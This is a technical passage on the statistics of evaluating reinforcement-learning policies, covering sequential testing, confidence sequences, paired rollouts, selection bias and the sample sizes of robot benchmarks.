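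Howard and colleagues simulate the same problem with a coin that gives +1 or −1. They flip it 100,000 times, recompute several intervals for its mean after every flip, and repeat the experiment 10,000 times. The share of repetitions in which the ordinary interval has missed the true mean at least once climbs far above 5%. Hoeffding's interval is wider and valid at any sample size fixed in advance, but not at all sample sizes at once, so its share also passes 5%. For two intervals designed for continuous checking, the share stays within 5%.

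Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, has the same problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) find that it reports false differences more than 5% of the time when applied after every trial, up to 500 trials per policy. Extending an inconclusive evaluation also raises the error rate, though by less. If an engineer doubles the number of rollouts only when the first batch gives no clear answer, then tests again, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8%.

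If the engineer plans a few looks in advance, dividing $\delta$ equally among them restores the guarantee. With ten looks at 0.5% each, the number of rollouts Hoeffding's inequality requires for a tolerance of 20 rises from 4,612 to 7,490. Better methods allow a look after every rollout and need fewer rollouts in total.

### How far does the average stray in the long run?

No fixed multiple of the standard error is wide enough for unlimited checking. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact rate at which the multiple has to grow. Khinchin first proved it for coin flips, and Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *An Asymptotic Law of the Iterated Logarithm for KL_inf*, state the general version for independent draws with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. With probability 1,

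$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{\bar G_n - \mu}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 \ln\ln n \,/\, n}} = 1 ,$$

and the corresponding lower limit is −1. If a boundary is 1% wider than the expression under the fraction line, the error crosses it only finitely often. If the boundary is 1% narrower, the error crosses it again and again, forever. An engineer who waits for the ordinary 95% interval to exclude the true value will therefore always succeed eventually.

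The required multiple, $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, grows extremely slowly, from 1.97 standard errors at a thousand rollouts to 2.29 at a million and 3.30 at $10^{100}$. These multiples can't be used to build an interval, because the law describes only the limit and gives no failure probability for any finite $n$. At a thousand rollouts, its boundary is no wider than the ordinary interval, which peeking invalidates.

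Ram and Ramdas prove the same law for a statistic that many stopping rules use, the smallest change to the observed distribution, measured by relative entropy, that would raise its mean to the true value. Multiplying this statistic by $n$ gives the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who bets that the mean is lower, using the fixed stake that turned out best. This logarithm keeps returning to about $\ln\ln n$, so a gambler who could choose the stake in hindsight would keep reaching larger profits by betting against the truth. A betting interval therefore requires the gambler to fix each stake before seeing the result.

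The law also applies to a single long rollout. Sayedana and colleagues prove it for the difference between the return and $TJ$, with the accumulated one-step variance replacing $n\sigma^2$, provided that this variance grows without limit. For the machine after 100,000 steps, the boundary is about 1,060 on either side of 50,000.

### A bound for every sample size at once

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Howard and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the interval at the stopping time containing the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ under any stopping rule.

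The proofs start from the exponential in the Azuma–Hoeffding argument. Let $M_t$ be the sum of $t$ martingale differences, each at most 1 in size, and for any number $\lambda$ define

$$X_t = \exp\left(\lambda M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 t\right).$$

Hoeffding's bound on the exponential implies that the expected value of $X_{t+1}$ given the past is at most $X_t$. A process with this property is a supermartingale. $X_t$ starts at 1, so its mean never exceeds 1.

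Now let $\tau$ be the first time that $X_t$ reaches $1/\delta$, if it ever does. This is a stopping time, because we can always tell from the data so far whether $X_t$ has reached $1/\delta$. By the optional stopping theorem, the mean of a non-negative supermartingale at any stopping time is at most its starting value. We can therefore apply Markov's inequality at $\tau$ instead of at a fixed time, which shows that the chance that $X_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

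Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on the sum. For positive $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $t$ satisfies

$$M_t < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda t}{2} .$$

The boundary is a straight line, and $\lambda$ determines where it is tightest. With half of $\delta = 0.05$ on each side and $\lambda = 0.0272$, the line passes through 272 at $t = 10{,}000$. This equals the Azuma–Hoeffding bound for a sum of 10,000 terms, so an engineer who mainly cares about one sample size can monitor the sum throughout without loosening the bound at that size. But the error bound per step, which is the line divided by $t$, stays above 0.0136 however long the rollout runs.

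Averaging over $\lambda$ bends the line into a curve. An average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale, so the stopping argument still works. With weights from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$, the average has a closed form, and Howard and colleagues obtain the two-sided boundary

$$|M_t| < \sqrt{(t+\rho)\,\ln\frac{t+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}} .$$

The engineer picks $\rho$ in advance to make the boundary tight near the sample size they expect. At $\delta = 0.05$, the boundary is tightest at a given $t$ when $\rho$ is about $0.12\,t$. The boundary grows like $\sqrt{t \ln t}$, slightly faster than the law of the iterated logarithm requires.

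To reach the slower rate, the average needs more weight near $\lambda = 0$, because small values of $\lambda$ give the lines that are tight at late times. Balsubramani (2014), in *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration*, uses weights proportional to $1/(|\lambda| \ln^2(1/|\lambda|))$. The resulting bound holds for all $t$ after a starting time at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

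$$|M_t| \le \sqrt{3t\left(2\ln\ln\tfrac{3t}{2} + \ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}\right)} ,$$

unless the sum is smaller than 1 anyway. The starting time comes from a preliminary step in the proof, which uses up half of $\delta$ to show that $|M_t|$ stays below about $0.086\,t$. Balsubramani says that $173\ln(4/\delta)$ steps are enough, or 759 at $\delta = 0.05$. However, the formula in the more precise version of the theorem gives $272\ln(4/\delta)$, or 1,191 steps, and a cautious engineer should use that. The same version has about 2.37 where the bound above has 3/2, which hardly matters: at 10,000 steps it changes the bound from 496 to 499.

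Balsubramani also proves that this bound's dependence on $t$ and $\delta$ can't be improved. With probability at least $\delta$, the running total of fair coin flips exceeds a limit of the same form with smaller constants. This result is purely theoretical, because with the printed constants it requires $\delta$ below 1/1,458 and more than $10^{2500}$ flips.

Howard and colleagues reach the iterated-logarithm rate in another way, which they call stitching. They divide time into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and use a separate straight line in each. The lines share $\delta$, with the $k$-th line getting a share proportional to $1/k^{1.4}$, so the shares add up to a finite total. By time $t$ there have been about $\log_2 t$ periods, and the logarithm of the current line's share therefore involves $\ln\ln t$. Smoothing the pieces gives

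$$|M_t| < 1.7\sqrt{t\left(\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln\frac{10.4}{\delta}\right)} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 1 .$$

The table compares these bounds at $\delta = 0.05$ for a sum of differences at most 1 in size. The line and the normal mixture are tuned for 10,000 steps.

| Bound | Holds for all $t$ at once | 2,000 steps | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | no | 121 | 272 | 859 | 2,716 |
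| Straight line | yes | 163 | 272 | 1,494 | 13,717 |
| Normal mixture | yes | 150 | 304 | 1,026 | 3,566 |
| Howard, closed form | yes | 186 | 421 | 1,354 | 4,340 |
| Balsubramani | yes, after the start | 217 | 496 | 1,610 | 5,196 |

The slower growth rate has little practical value here. The closed-form stitched bound becomes narrower than the tuned mixture only after about 1.5 billion steps, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is essential. At 10,000 steps the mixture is 12% wider than the fixed-time bound, so it needs 25% more data for the same tolerance.

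### Watching one long rollout

The surprises in a rollout are martingale differences of size at most $K$, so these bounds apply to returns. Sayedana and colleagues use Balsubramani's theorem to show that, after a starting time,

$$\left|G_T - TJ\right| \le \max\left\{ K\sqrt{3T\left(2\ln\ln\tfrac{3T}{2} + \ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}\right)},\; K^2 \right\} + H .$$

For the machine at 100,000 steps, this bound is ±7,252 around 50,000, compared with ±3,870 from their Azuma–Hoeffding version. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound is always narrower for any single $T$ chosen in advance, so the wider bound is useful only because it holds for every $T$ at once. Their average-reward theorem puts "for all $T$" before "with probability at least $1-\delta$", which could suggest a separate guarantee for each $T$. Their finite-horizon theorem explicitly gives one guarantee covering every $T$, and Balsubramani's theorem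 supports reading the average-reward theorem the same way.

Their starting time needs a correction. Balsubramani's condition is that the sum of the squared limits, here $K^2 T$, reaches $173\ln(4/\delta)$. The bound therefore starts at

$$T \ge \frac{173\ln(4/\delta)}{K^2} ,$$

but Sayedana and colleagues print $173/K$ in place of $173/K^2$. When $K$ is above 1, the printed time is merely later than necessary, at 169 steps instead of 38 for the machine. When $K$ is below 1, it is too early. At $K = 0.5$ the formula requires 3,033 steps, and the paper's version gives 1,517. Rescaling the rewards so that $K = 1$ avoids the discrepancy, and the start is then 759 steps. With 272 in place of 173, all the times from the corrected formula rise by 57%.

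All these proofs use only the bound on the exponential, so an engineer with the same knowledge of the machine can again replace $K$ with $H/2$ and get a considerably tighter interval. A normal mixture tuned for 100,000 steps then gives ±2,404 at step 100,000, compared with ±2,152 if the engineer looks only once.

This makes early stopping practical. Suppose the engineer wants to confirm that the machine works more than 40% of the time and tunes the mixture for 5,000 steps. The evaluation can end as soon as the average reward exceeds 0.4 by more than the half-width, which typically happens after about 5,900 steps. If the machine worked 70% of the time with the same span, the evaluation would end much sooner.

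Discounted returns rarely need an iterated-logarithm bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared weights of the surprises add up to at most 49.3, so a single linear bound can cover the whole rollout. As a result, the ±82 from the Azuma–Hoeffding bound holds at all steps simultaneously, if the forecast includes the reward still to come. The iterated-logarithm bound that Sayedana and colleagues give for this setting applies, when $K = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9993.

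### Stopping between rollouts

Checking results as they arrive doesn't always save rollouts. If the engineer wants a tolerance of 20 and knows only the range of returns, a normal mixture reaches it after 5,759 rollouts whatever the results are, so a fixed plan of 4,612 is better. Early stopping helps when the number of rollouts needed depends on the results. For example, if the engineer needs to know whether the expected return exceeds a requirement $m$, fewer rollouts are needed when it is far above $m$.

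The betting method gives a simple procedure for returns that can't be negative:

1. Before the first rollout, choose $m$, $\delta$ and a budget of rollouts. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Choose a stake between 0 and 1, using only the returns so far.
3. Run a rollout with return $G$ and multiply the wealth by $1 + \text{stake} \times (G/m - 1)$.
4. If the wealth has reached $1/\delta$, stop and conclude that the expected return exceeds $m$.
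5. If the budget is used up, stop without a conclusion. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the expected return is $m$ or less, the wealth is a supermartingale, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can also extend the budget later and continue from the same wealth, which a fixed-size test doesn't allow.

With a stake of 1, step 3 multiplies the wealth by $G/m$. For a requirement of 450, the engineer's five returns of 468, 541, 437, 489 and 430 bring the wealth to 1.26. The colleague's five raise it to 2.64, still far below 20. Since the machine's expected return is 500, the wealth reaches 20 after about 30 rollouts on average. The worn machine, with an expected return of about 455, needs about 540 rollouts. An engineer with a fixed plan would have to choose between these two numbers of rollouts before knowing which machine they had.

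With a stake of 1, a single return of 0 reduces the wealth to 0, and no later result can restore it. A stake of ½ leaves some wealth after a return of 0, but the new machine then takes nearly 60 rollouts instead of 30.

Reaching the budget without a conclusion doesn't show that the policy falls short. To test for that too, the engineer can run a second bet in the opposite direction and give each bet half of $\delta$. The second bet requires an upper limit on returns. The plain average at stopping tends to be too high, since evaluations that stop early are the ones that began with lucky returns. A confidence sequence remains valid at that point.

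### Rollouts saved on robots

Robot trials are slow and expensive, so roboticists have begun to use sequential tests to compare policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed one called STEP for trials that succeed or fail. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the allowed error probability equally among them. For each number of trials, a computer finds the largest set of success-count combinations at which the test can stop without exceeding the error allowed so far.

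*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential comparison to any score with a known range, including returns. After each pair of rollouts, its method, N-SCORE, multiplies the wealth by 1 plus a stake times the difference between the two scores, and it stops when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. The paper states its guarantee as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof limits a different quantity, the chance that the test declares the new policy better when it is no better.

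The savings below come from applying the tests to recorded results in their original order. Each comparison is between two policies or two sets of conditions, and the counts include the rollouts of both. Where a test reached no decision, its count is the total number of rollouts planned for that task.

| Comparison | Score | Test | Fixed plan | Rollouts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot folding a towel, earlier and later training | success | STEP | 100 | 38 |
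| Real robot cleaning a spill, familiar and new objects | success | STEP | 100 | 16 |
| Three simulated tasks, two versions of one model | success | STEP | 3,000 | 784 |
| Five real tasks, with and without pretraining | success | STEP | 500 | 376 |
| The same real tasks | partial credit | N-SCORE | 500 | 286 |
| Five simulated tasks, with and without pretraining | success | STEP | 2,000 | 1,280 |
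| The same simulated tasks | partial credit | N-SCORE | 2,000 | 598 |
| Seven simulated control tasks, PPO and DDPG | return | N-SCORE | 14,000 | 894 |
| The same control tasks, SAC and TD3 | return | N-SCORE | 14,000 | 2,758 |

The towel and spill tests could stop early because the differences were large, with success rates of 56% and 92% in one and 28% and 80% in the other. On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, the observed gaps were 8 and 9 percentage points, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials per policy.

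The percentages saved depend heavily on the fixed plan, which is often arbitrary. In the last two rows it was 1,000 rollouts per policy and task, far more than most of these comparisons needed. PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. N-SCORE separated the PPO and DDPG policies within 40 rollouts each on five of the seven tasks, but took 267 on balancing a pendulum. A smaller fixed plan would have saved rollouts on the five easy tasks but might have missed the difference on the pendulum, and nobody knew in advance which tasks would be easy. A sequential test also needs a maximum number of rollouts, because some comparisons never trigger a stop. On the pendulum, the SAC and TD3 policies both earned the maximum return every time, so that task ran to the limit and accounts for 2,000 of the 2,758 rollouts.

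A more informative score can save more rollouts than a better test. Giving partial credit for completed subtasks cut the rollouts needed for the five simulated tasks by more than half compared with STEP, which used only success or failure. By contrast, the older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas would have needed 604 simulated rollouts to N-SCORE's 598, and 260 real ones to N-SCORE's 286. N-SCORE has a clear advantage in some harder cases, such as PPO and DDPG on the pendulum, where the older method needed 677 rollouts per policy.

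In the three simulated tasks of the third row, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two other sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The test that needed 554 has to remain valid for any number of trials, so it reserves some of its error probability for trials that will never happen. The test that needed 578 has a fixed maximum number of trials, as STEP does, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that works poorly when success rates are close to 0 or 1. STEP's exact maximum matters little when the difference between the policies is large. On the towel task, raising it from 50 to 500 trials per policy only delayed the decision from 19 trials to 23.

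Ranking several policies requires many pairwise comparisons, and a simple correction divides the allowed error probability among all pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each decided pair's share to the pairs that are still open, and directs new trials to the policies in those pairs. The starting shares can reflect earlier results or simulations, and the guarantee holds even if these are misleading. On recorded real-robot trials of four policies, the method needed about half as many trials as the simple correction to settle the full order. In tests on artificial data, the saving ranged from 37% for ten policies with up to 5,000 trials each to under 1% for fifteen policies with up to 500 each. In the fifteen-policy test, it also decided 98 of the 105 pairs, compared with 93 for the simple correction.

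## How many rollouts tell two policies apart?

An engineer needs about 900 rollouts of each policy to tell an 80% success rate from an 85% one. Tests on real robots rarely include that many. Giving both policies the same start states and random numbers can reduce the number needed, sometimes by a factor of nearly fifty in a simulator. But to find out which training method is better, the engineer has to train more policies, because extra rollouts of the same two help little.

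### The gap between two averages

Suppose the engineer runs each policy $n$ times and all the rollouts are independent. The variances of the two averages then add, so the difference between them has variance $(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/n$. Under the normal approximation, the engineer declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. If the policies are equally good, this happens in 5% of evaluations, which is the significance level. The power is the chance of declaring a difference when there really is one. It reaches 80% when the true gap $\Delta$ lies 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold, and solving for $n$ gives

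$$n \ge \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2} .$$

A success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ per rollout, so rates of 80% and 85% have variances of 0.16 and 0.1275. With a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 903 rollouts of each policy.

Suppose a new maintenance rule for the machine that works half the time lowers its breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.096. This adds about 10 working steps in 1,000, and the engineer needs about 345 rollouts under each rule to detect the difference with 80% power. With five rollouts under each rule, as in the first example, the engineer has that power only if the difference is at least about 84 steps.

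These counts have only the weaker, large-$n$ guarantee. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead would require 4,069 rollouts of each policy for the 80% and 85% success rates. Engineers also commonly compute a 95% interval for each policy and declare a difference only if the two intervals don't overlap. This test is stricter than it looks because it adds the two half-widths instead of combining the variances, which raises the count from 903 to about 1,500.

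With 50 rollouts of each policy, the power is only about 10%, and the worse policy gets the higher score in about a fifth of evaluations. The observed gap must reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, which is three times the true gap, so every significant result greatly exaggerates the difference.

### Giving both policies the same luck

If both policies face the same conditions, some of the luck cancels in the difference. Suppose the engineer runs $n$ pairs of rollouts, with the same start state and random numbers for both members of a pair. With $\rho$ for the correlation between their returns, the average difference has variance

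$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(G^{(1)}, G^{(2)})}{n} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n} .$$

When the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the required number of rollouts by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 cuts that number by 90%, and a negative correlation makes pairing require more rollouts than independent sampling.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared random seeds, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when computed from the differences within pairs, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the same 44 runs were treated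 as independent. Sharing seeds therefore narrows the interval only if the analysis also uses the pairing.

Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because the result also depends on how the simulator uses its random numbers. Suppose the machine's simulator draws one number between 0 and 1 at each step. In one version of the code, a low number breaks a working machine and a number above 0.9 repairs a broken one. The copies under the old and new rules then separate only when both are working and the number falls between 0.096 and 0.1. This happens about twice in 1,000 steps, and they are back in the same state about five steps later. Their returns have a correlation of 0.98, and the formula gives seven pairs instead of 345 rollouts of each. (Seven is too few for the normal approximation, so a careful engineer would run more.)

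In another version, a machine in either state switches whenever the number is below its switching probability. Each copy on its own behaves as before. But once the two are in different states, they stay that way for about 500 steps on average, because a low number usually breaks one and repairs the other. The correlation falls to 0.25, and the engineer needs about 260 pairs.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies shared randomness in the training of language-model agents, traces the use of shared random numbers to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall and gives an example where sharing them does not reduce variance. Two policies may also use up random numbers at different rates, and then the same event no longer gets the same random number under both policies, even with the same seed. One way to prevent this is to attach each random number to a particular event instead of to a position in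 the sequence.

On a real robot, the engineer can usually match only the starting conditions. This can still help a lot, because an object's position on the table may largely determine whether the robot can grasp it.

When each rollout simply succeeds or fails, the variance of the difference within a pair is $d - \Delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of pairs in which exactly one policy succeeds and $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates. Independent policies with success rates of 80% and 85% have different outcomes in 29% of pairs, so the comparison again needs about 900 pairs. If matching the start states lowers $d$ to 10%, about 310 pairs are enough. If the better policy succeeds wherever the other does, $d$ reaches its minimum of 5% and about 150 pairs are enough.

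Abuelsamen uses this kind of calculation to recommend 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference between two robot-hand policies. Unpaired tests of policies with success rates of 50% and 70% would need about 90 rollouts of each. To get 57, Abuelsamen assumes that one policy succeeds and the other fails in 30% of pairs, and notes that published papers don't report this rate. A short pilot could estimate it.

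### Choosing the best of many

An engineer who tests several policies and picks the one with the highest average will usually overestimate how good it is, because good luck helps a policy win. For example, suppose the engineer tries 20 maintenance rules that are in fact equally good and runs each five times. Each average has a standard deviation of 21, and the highest of the 20 will be about 540 on average, although every rule has an expected return of 500. For $k$ equally good policies with normally distributed averages, this bias is at most

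$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}} .$$

The simplest remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new rollouts. Their average is unbiased, and the engineer can apply any of the intervals for a single policy to them.

If the engineer wants the averages for all $k$ policies to be within $\varepsilon$ of their expected returns with probability at least $1-\delta$, each can have a failure probability of $\delta/k$, even if the policies share random numbers. In the range-based and span-based counts, $\ln(2k/\delta)$ then replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$, so the count per policy grows only like $\log k$, but the total grows like $k \log k$. For the machine with a tolerance of 20, the span bound rises from 116 rollouts for one rule to 209 per rule for 20 rules. If every average is within 20 of its expected return, the rule with the highest average has an expected return at most 40 below that of the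 best rule.

Selection also happens within a single training run, which produces a long sequence of policies. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing from that sequence in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*: taking the last policy, taking the one with the best returns during training, and running separate validation episodes. They trained with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, using 30 seeds for each. To measure the policies' quality, they ran every policy in a task from the same 500 start states, so the comparisons were paired. Validation chose a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons, although it used only five episodes per check. A few noisy rollouts can therefore be enough for a useful choice, but the winning five-episode average still overestimates the chosen policy's return on average.

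Leaderboards have the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates it for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test for AI systems, and adjusts the top score by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The adjustment is nearly the same whether it resamples individual tasks or whole software repositories, but 13 models share the leading tier with the first method and only four with the second. The number of contenders therefore depends heavily on which results are treated as independent.

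### A policy and the method that trained it

A comparison of training methods has to allow for variation between training runs as well as between rollouts. Suppose a method's policies have expected returns that vary with variance $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$, and each policy's return has variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ training runs and $n$ rollouts of each resulting policy, the overall average has variance

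$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn} .$$

Increasing $n$ reduces only the second term. If the expected returns of trained maintenance policies have a standard deviation of 20, then 10,000 rollouts of one policy leave a standard deviation of 20 in the estimate for the method. Five policies with 20 rollouts each reduce it to about 10, using a hundredth as many rollouts. If one training run takes as much compute as $c$ rollouts, the most efficient number of rollouts per policy is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2/\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}$. With $c = 10{,}000$ this is about 237, and any further compute should go to more training runs.

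*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly in a test ($p = 0.0016$). The p-value was probably too small, because the test used scores from the whole of training, and successive scores from one run depend on each other. The two-level formula guards against treating many results from a few runs as independent evidence. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) then applied power analysis to the number of training runs.

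*SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, and 38 of them did not discuss multiple training runs or variance. Even three runs are often too few. In *CRAX* (2026), three runs on a set of simulated safety tasks did not establish how the methods ranked. On two of the tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

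The source of the variation depends on the measure. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained agents with and without memory on a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each, and evaluated every policy three more times. The analysis separates variation between training runs, between maps and between repeated attempts. Some maps are harder for every agent. This effect cancels out when both agents face the same maps, but it adds uncertainty to any claim about new maps.

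About ten paired training runs can detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance came from evaluation noise. More rollouts would reduce that noise, but even a perfect evaluation would still require about 24 training runs.

At the other extreme, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that re-evaluating a fixed policy always gave the same result, so there was no evaluation noise. Most of the variation came from the batch of training data and unexplained differences between runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) examined a common design of ten training runs with ten episodes each, and found that more episodes would reduce the variance only slightly.

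If the final success rates of trained policies have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 99 training runs per method, even with unlimited rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, accepts a single run as evidence of a speed gain if the researcher repeats the timing, but not as evidence of a 2-point accuracy gain.

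### Two equally good policies on one run

Policies with the same expected return can still earn very different amounts on a given day. Sayedana and colleagues bound this difference by applying their average-reward theorem to each policy with half of $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\,\big|G^{(1)}_T - G^{(2)}_T\big| - T\,|J_1 - J_2|\,\Big| \le (K_1 + K_2)\sqrt{2T\ln(4/\delta)} + H_1 + H_2 .$$

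If both policies are optimal, $J_1 = J_2$, and their returns differ by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. Differences of that size do occur. When two independent copies of the machine follow the same maintenance rule, the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 67 over 1,000 steps and 671 over 100,000. The returns differ by 50 or more in 45% of pairs of 1,000-step rollouts.

For 1,000 steps, the bound allows a difference of 853, which is not much use when the largest possible difference is 1,000. If the two rollouts are independent, the engineer can treat all their surprises as one martingale and use $H/2$, which gives 304, while the normal approximation gives 131. Sayedana and colleagues' bound doesn't require independence, so it also covers policies that share random numbers.

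If two machines differ in average reward, the gap between their total rewards grows in proportion to $T$, so it eventually exceeds the noise, which grows as $\sqrt{T}$. When the average rewards differ by 0.01 per step, one rollout of about 350,000 steps on each machine detects the difference with 80% power. Separate 1,000-step rollouts need about the same total number of steps, because the machines mix quickly.

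The same noise matters for programs that learn while they act. Such a program's regret is the reward it loses compared with the optimal policy. Researchers measure regret over $T$ steps by subtracting the program's reward either from $TJ^*$, where $J^*$ is the optimal policy's long-run average reward, or from the reward the optimal policy would have earned on the same run. For example, a shop learning how much stock to order could compare its reward with what the best ordering rule would earn under average demand, or with what that rule would have earned from the customers who actually came.

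The program's own reward cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\big(G^*_T - G^{\text{program}}_T\big) - \big(TJ^* - G^{\text{program}}_T\big) = G^*_T - TJ^* .$$

This is just random variation in the optimal policy's return, and the average-reward theorem limits it to order $\sqrt{T}$. Sayedana and colleagues conclude that if one kind of regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, the other doesn't either. An earlier paper had claimed this without a proof. Researchers can therefore carry over a guarantee of order $\sqrt{T}$ from one kind of regret to the other without repeating the analysis.

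The equivalence doesn't extend to smaller regrets. If a program uses the optimal policy from the first step, its regret against that policy's realised reward is zero on every run, but its regret against the expected reward still varies by order $\sqrt{T}$. If the optimal policy had the original machine's returns, the 95% range over 1,000 steps would be about ±93. A measured regret can therefore be negative even when the program only followed the optimal policy.

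### What published evaluations can detect

Snyder and colleagues say that robot manipulation tests usually have 10 to 60 trials. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real-world trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

Some recent protocols use more rollouts. Abuelsamen describes one from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 rollouts per policy and task on hardware and 200 in simulation. The evaluators don't know which policy is running, and the policies run in random order so that gradual changes in the room or the robot don't bias the comparison. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses 300 simulated rollouts per policy and task but only 15 real ones, and reports Wilson intervals for both. On one real task, all three policies failed all 15 rollouts. The interval for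 each policy's success rate runs from 0 to 20%, so the policies could still differ considerably.

According to *CoTinyVLA* (2026), the standard procedure for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, is to run 50 rollouts on each of the ten tasks in a suite. A harder version, LIBERO-Plus, has 10,030 altered tasks, about 2,500 per suite, and runs each one once. A single rollout reveals little about that task, but the pooled score is fairly precise.

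The table shows the smallest gap in success rate that each design can detect with 80% power when the two policies' success rates average 50%. The calculation assumes independent rollouts and uses the normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest tests.

| Evaluation | Rollouts per policy | Detectable gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands, typical real test | 10–20 | 53–40 |
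| DuoBench, one real task | 15 | 46 |
| Toyota protocol, one real task | 50 | 27 |
| Toyota protocol, one simulated task | 200 | 14 |
| DuoBench, one simulated task | 300 | 11 |
| LIBERO, one suite | 500 | 9 |
| LIBERO-Plus, one suite | about 2,500 | 4 |

Small real-world tests can therefore confirm that a policy has gone from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, but not the gains of a few points that many papers report. Sequential tests, more detailed scores and pairing can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but 50 trials are usually still too few to detect a 5-point gap.

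*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* shows how much a score based on six rollouts per task variant can vary. Most of its resampled scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51, and the first six recorded rollouts gave 36.55, about two points above the score from all 50. Yet the paper's main claim is that an open-weight model with the paper's new control software beats GPT-6 Astra with different software, 31.39 to 28.97, and the open-weight score comes from only six episodes per task.

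If that score varies as much as those in the resampling test, its standard deviation is about 2, so a gap of 2.4 could easily be due to chance. Detecting such a gap with 80% power would take roughly 75 rollouts per variant for each system, and a single episode can last up to three hours. These estimates are rough because the resampled model also received depth images. The benefit of the new software is much clearer, since GPT-6 Astra itself scores 51.90 when using it.

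Even repeated tests of one policy give different scores. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran robot policies 10 to 100 times on the same simulated scenes. Randomness in the policies' choice of actions alone still moved the overall success rate by 2 to 3 points. Fixing the random seeds and noise, as the paper then did, makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't show how the policy would do on average with other noise.

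Simulated games and robots allow far larger samples. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* averages results over 10,000 rollouts in each of five trials for every policy and scene. That is more than enough to compare the policies, but conclusions about the reward designs used to train them still depend on the number of training runs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 39 AI models from 147,015 game episodes, using Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins, losses and draws. The average 95% interval is about 14 Elo points wide, and a 14-point lead means winning about 52% of games.

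*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses Elo ratings for small tests on real robots. They argue that awarding points for partial success assumes the distances between stages of a task are meaningful, whereas Elo requires only a judgment of which rollout went better. But a ranking by wins can differ from a ranking by expected return. The policy that usually returns 100 and loses 10,000 once in a thousand rollouts has an expected return of only 89.9, yet it would win 99.9% of pairs against a policy that always returns 95.
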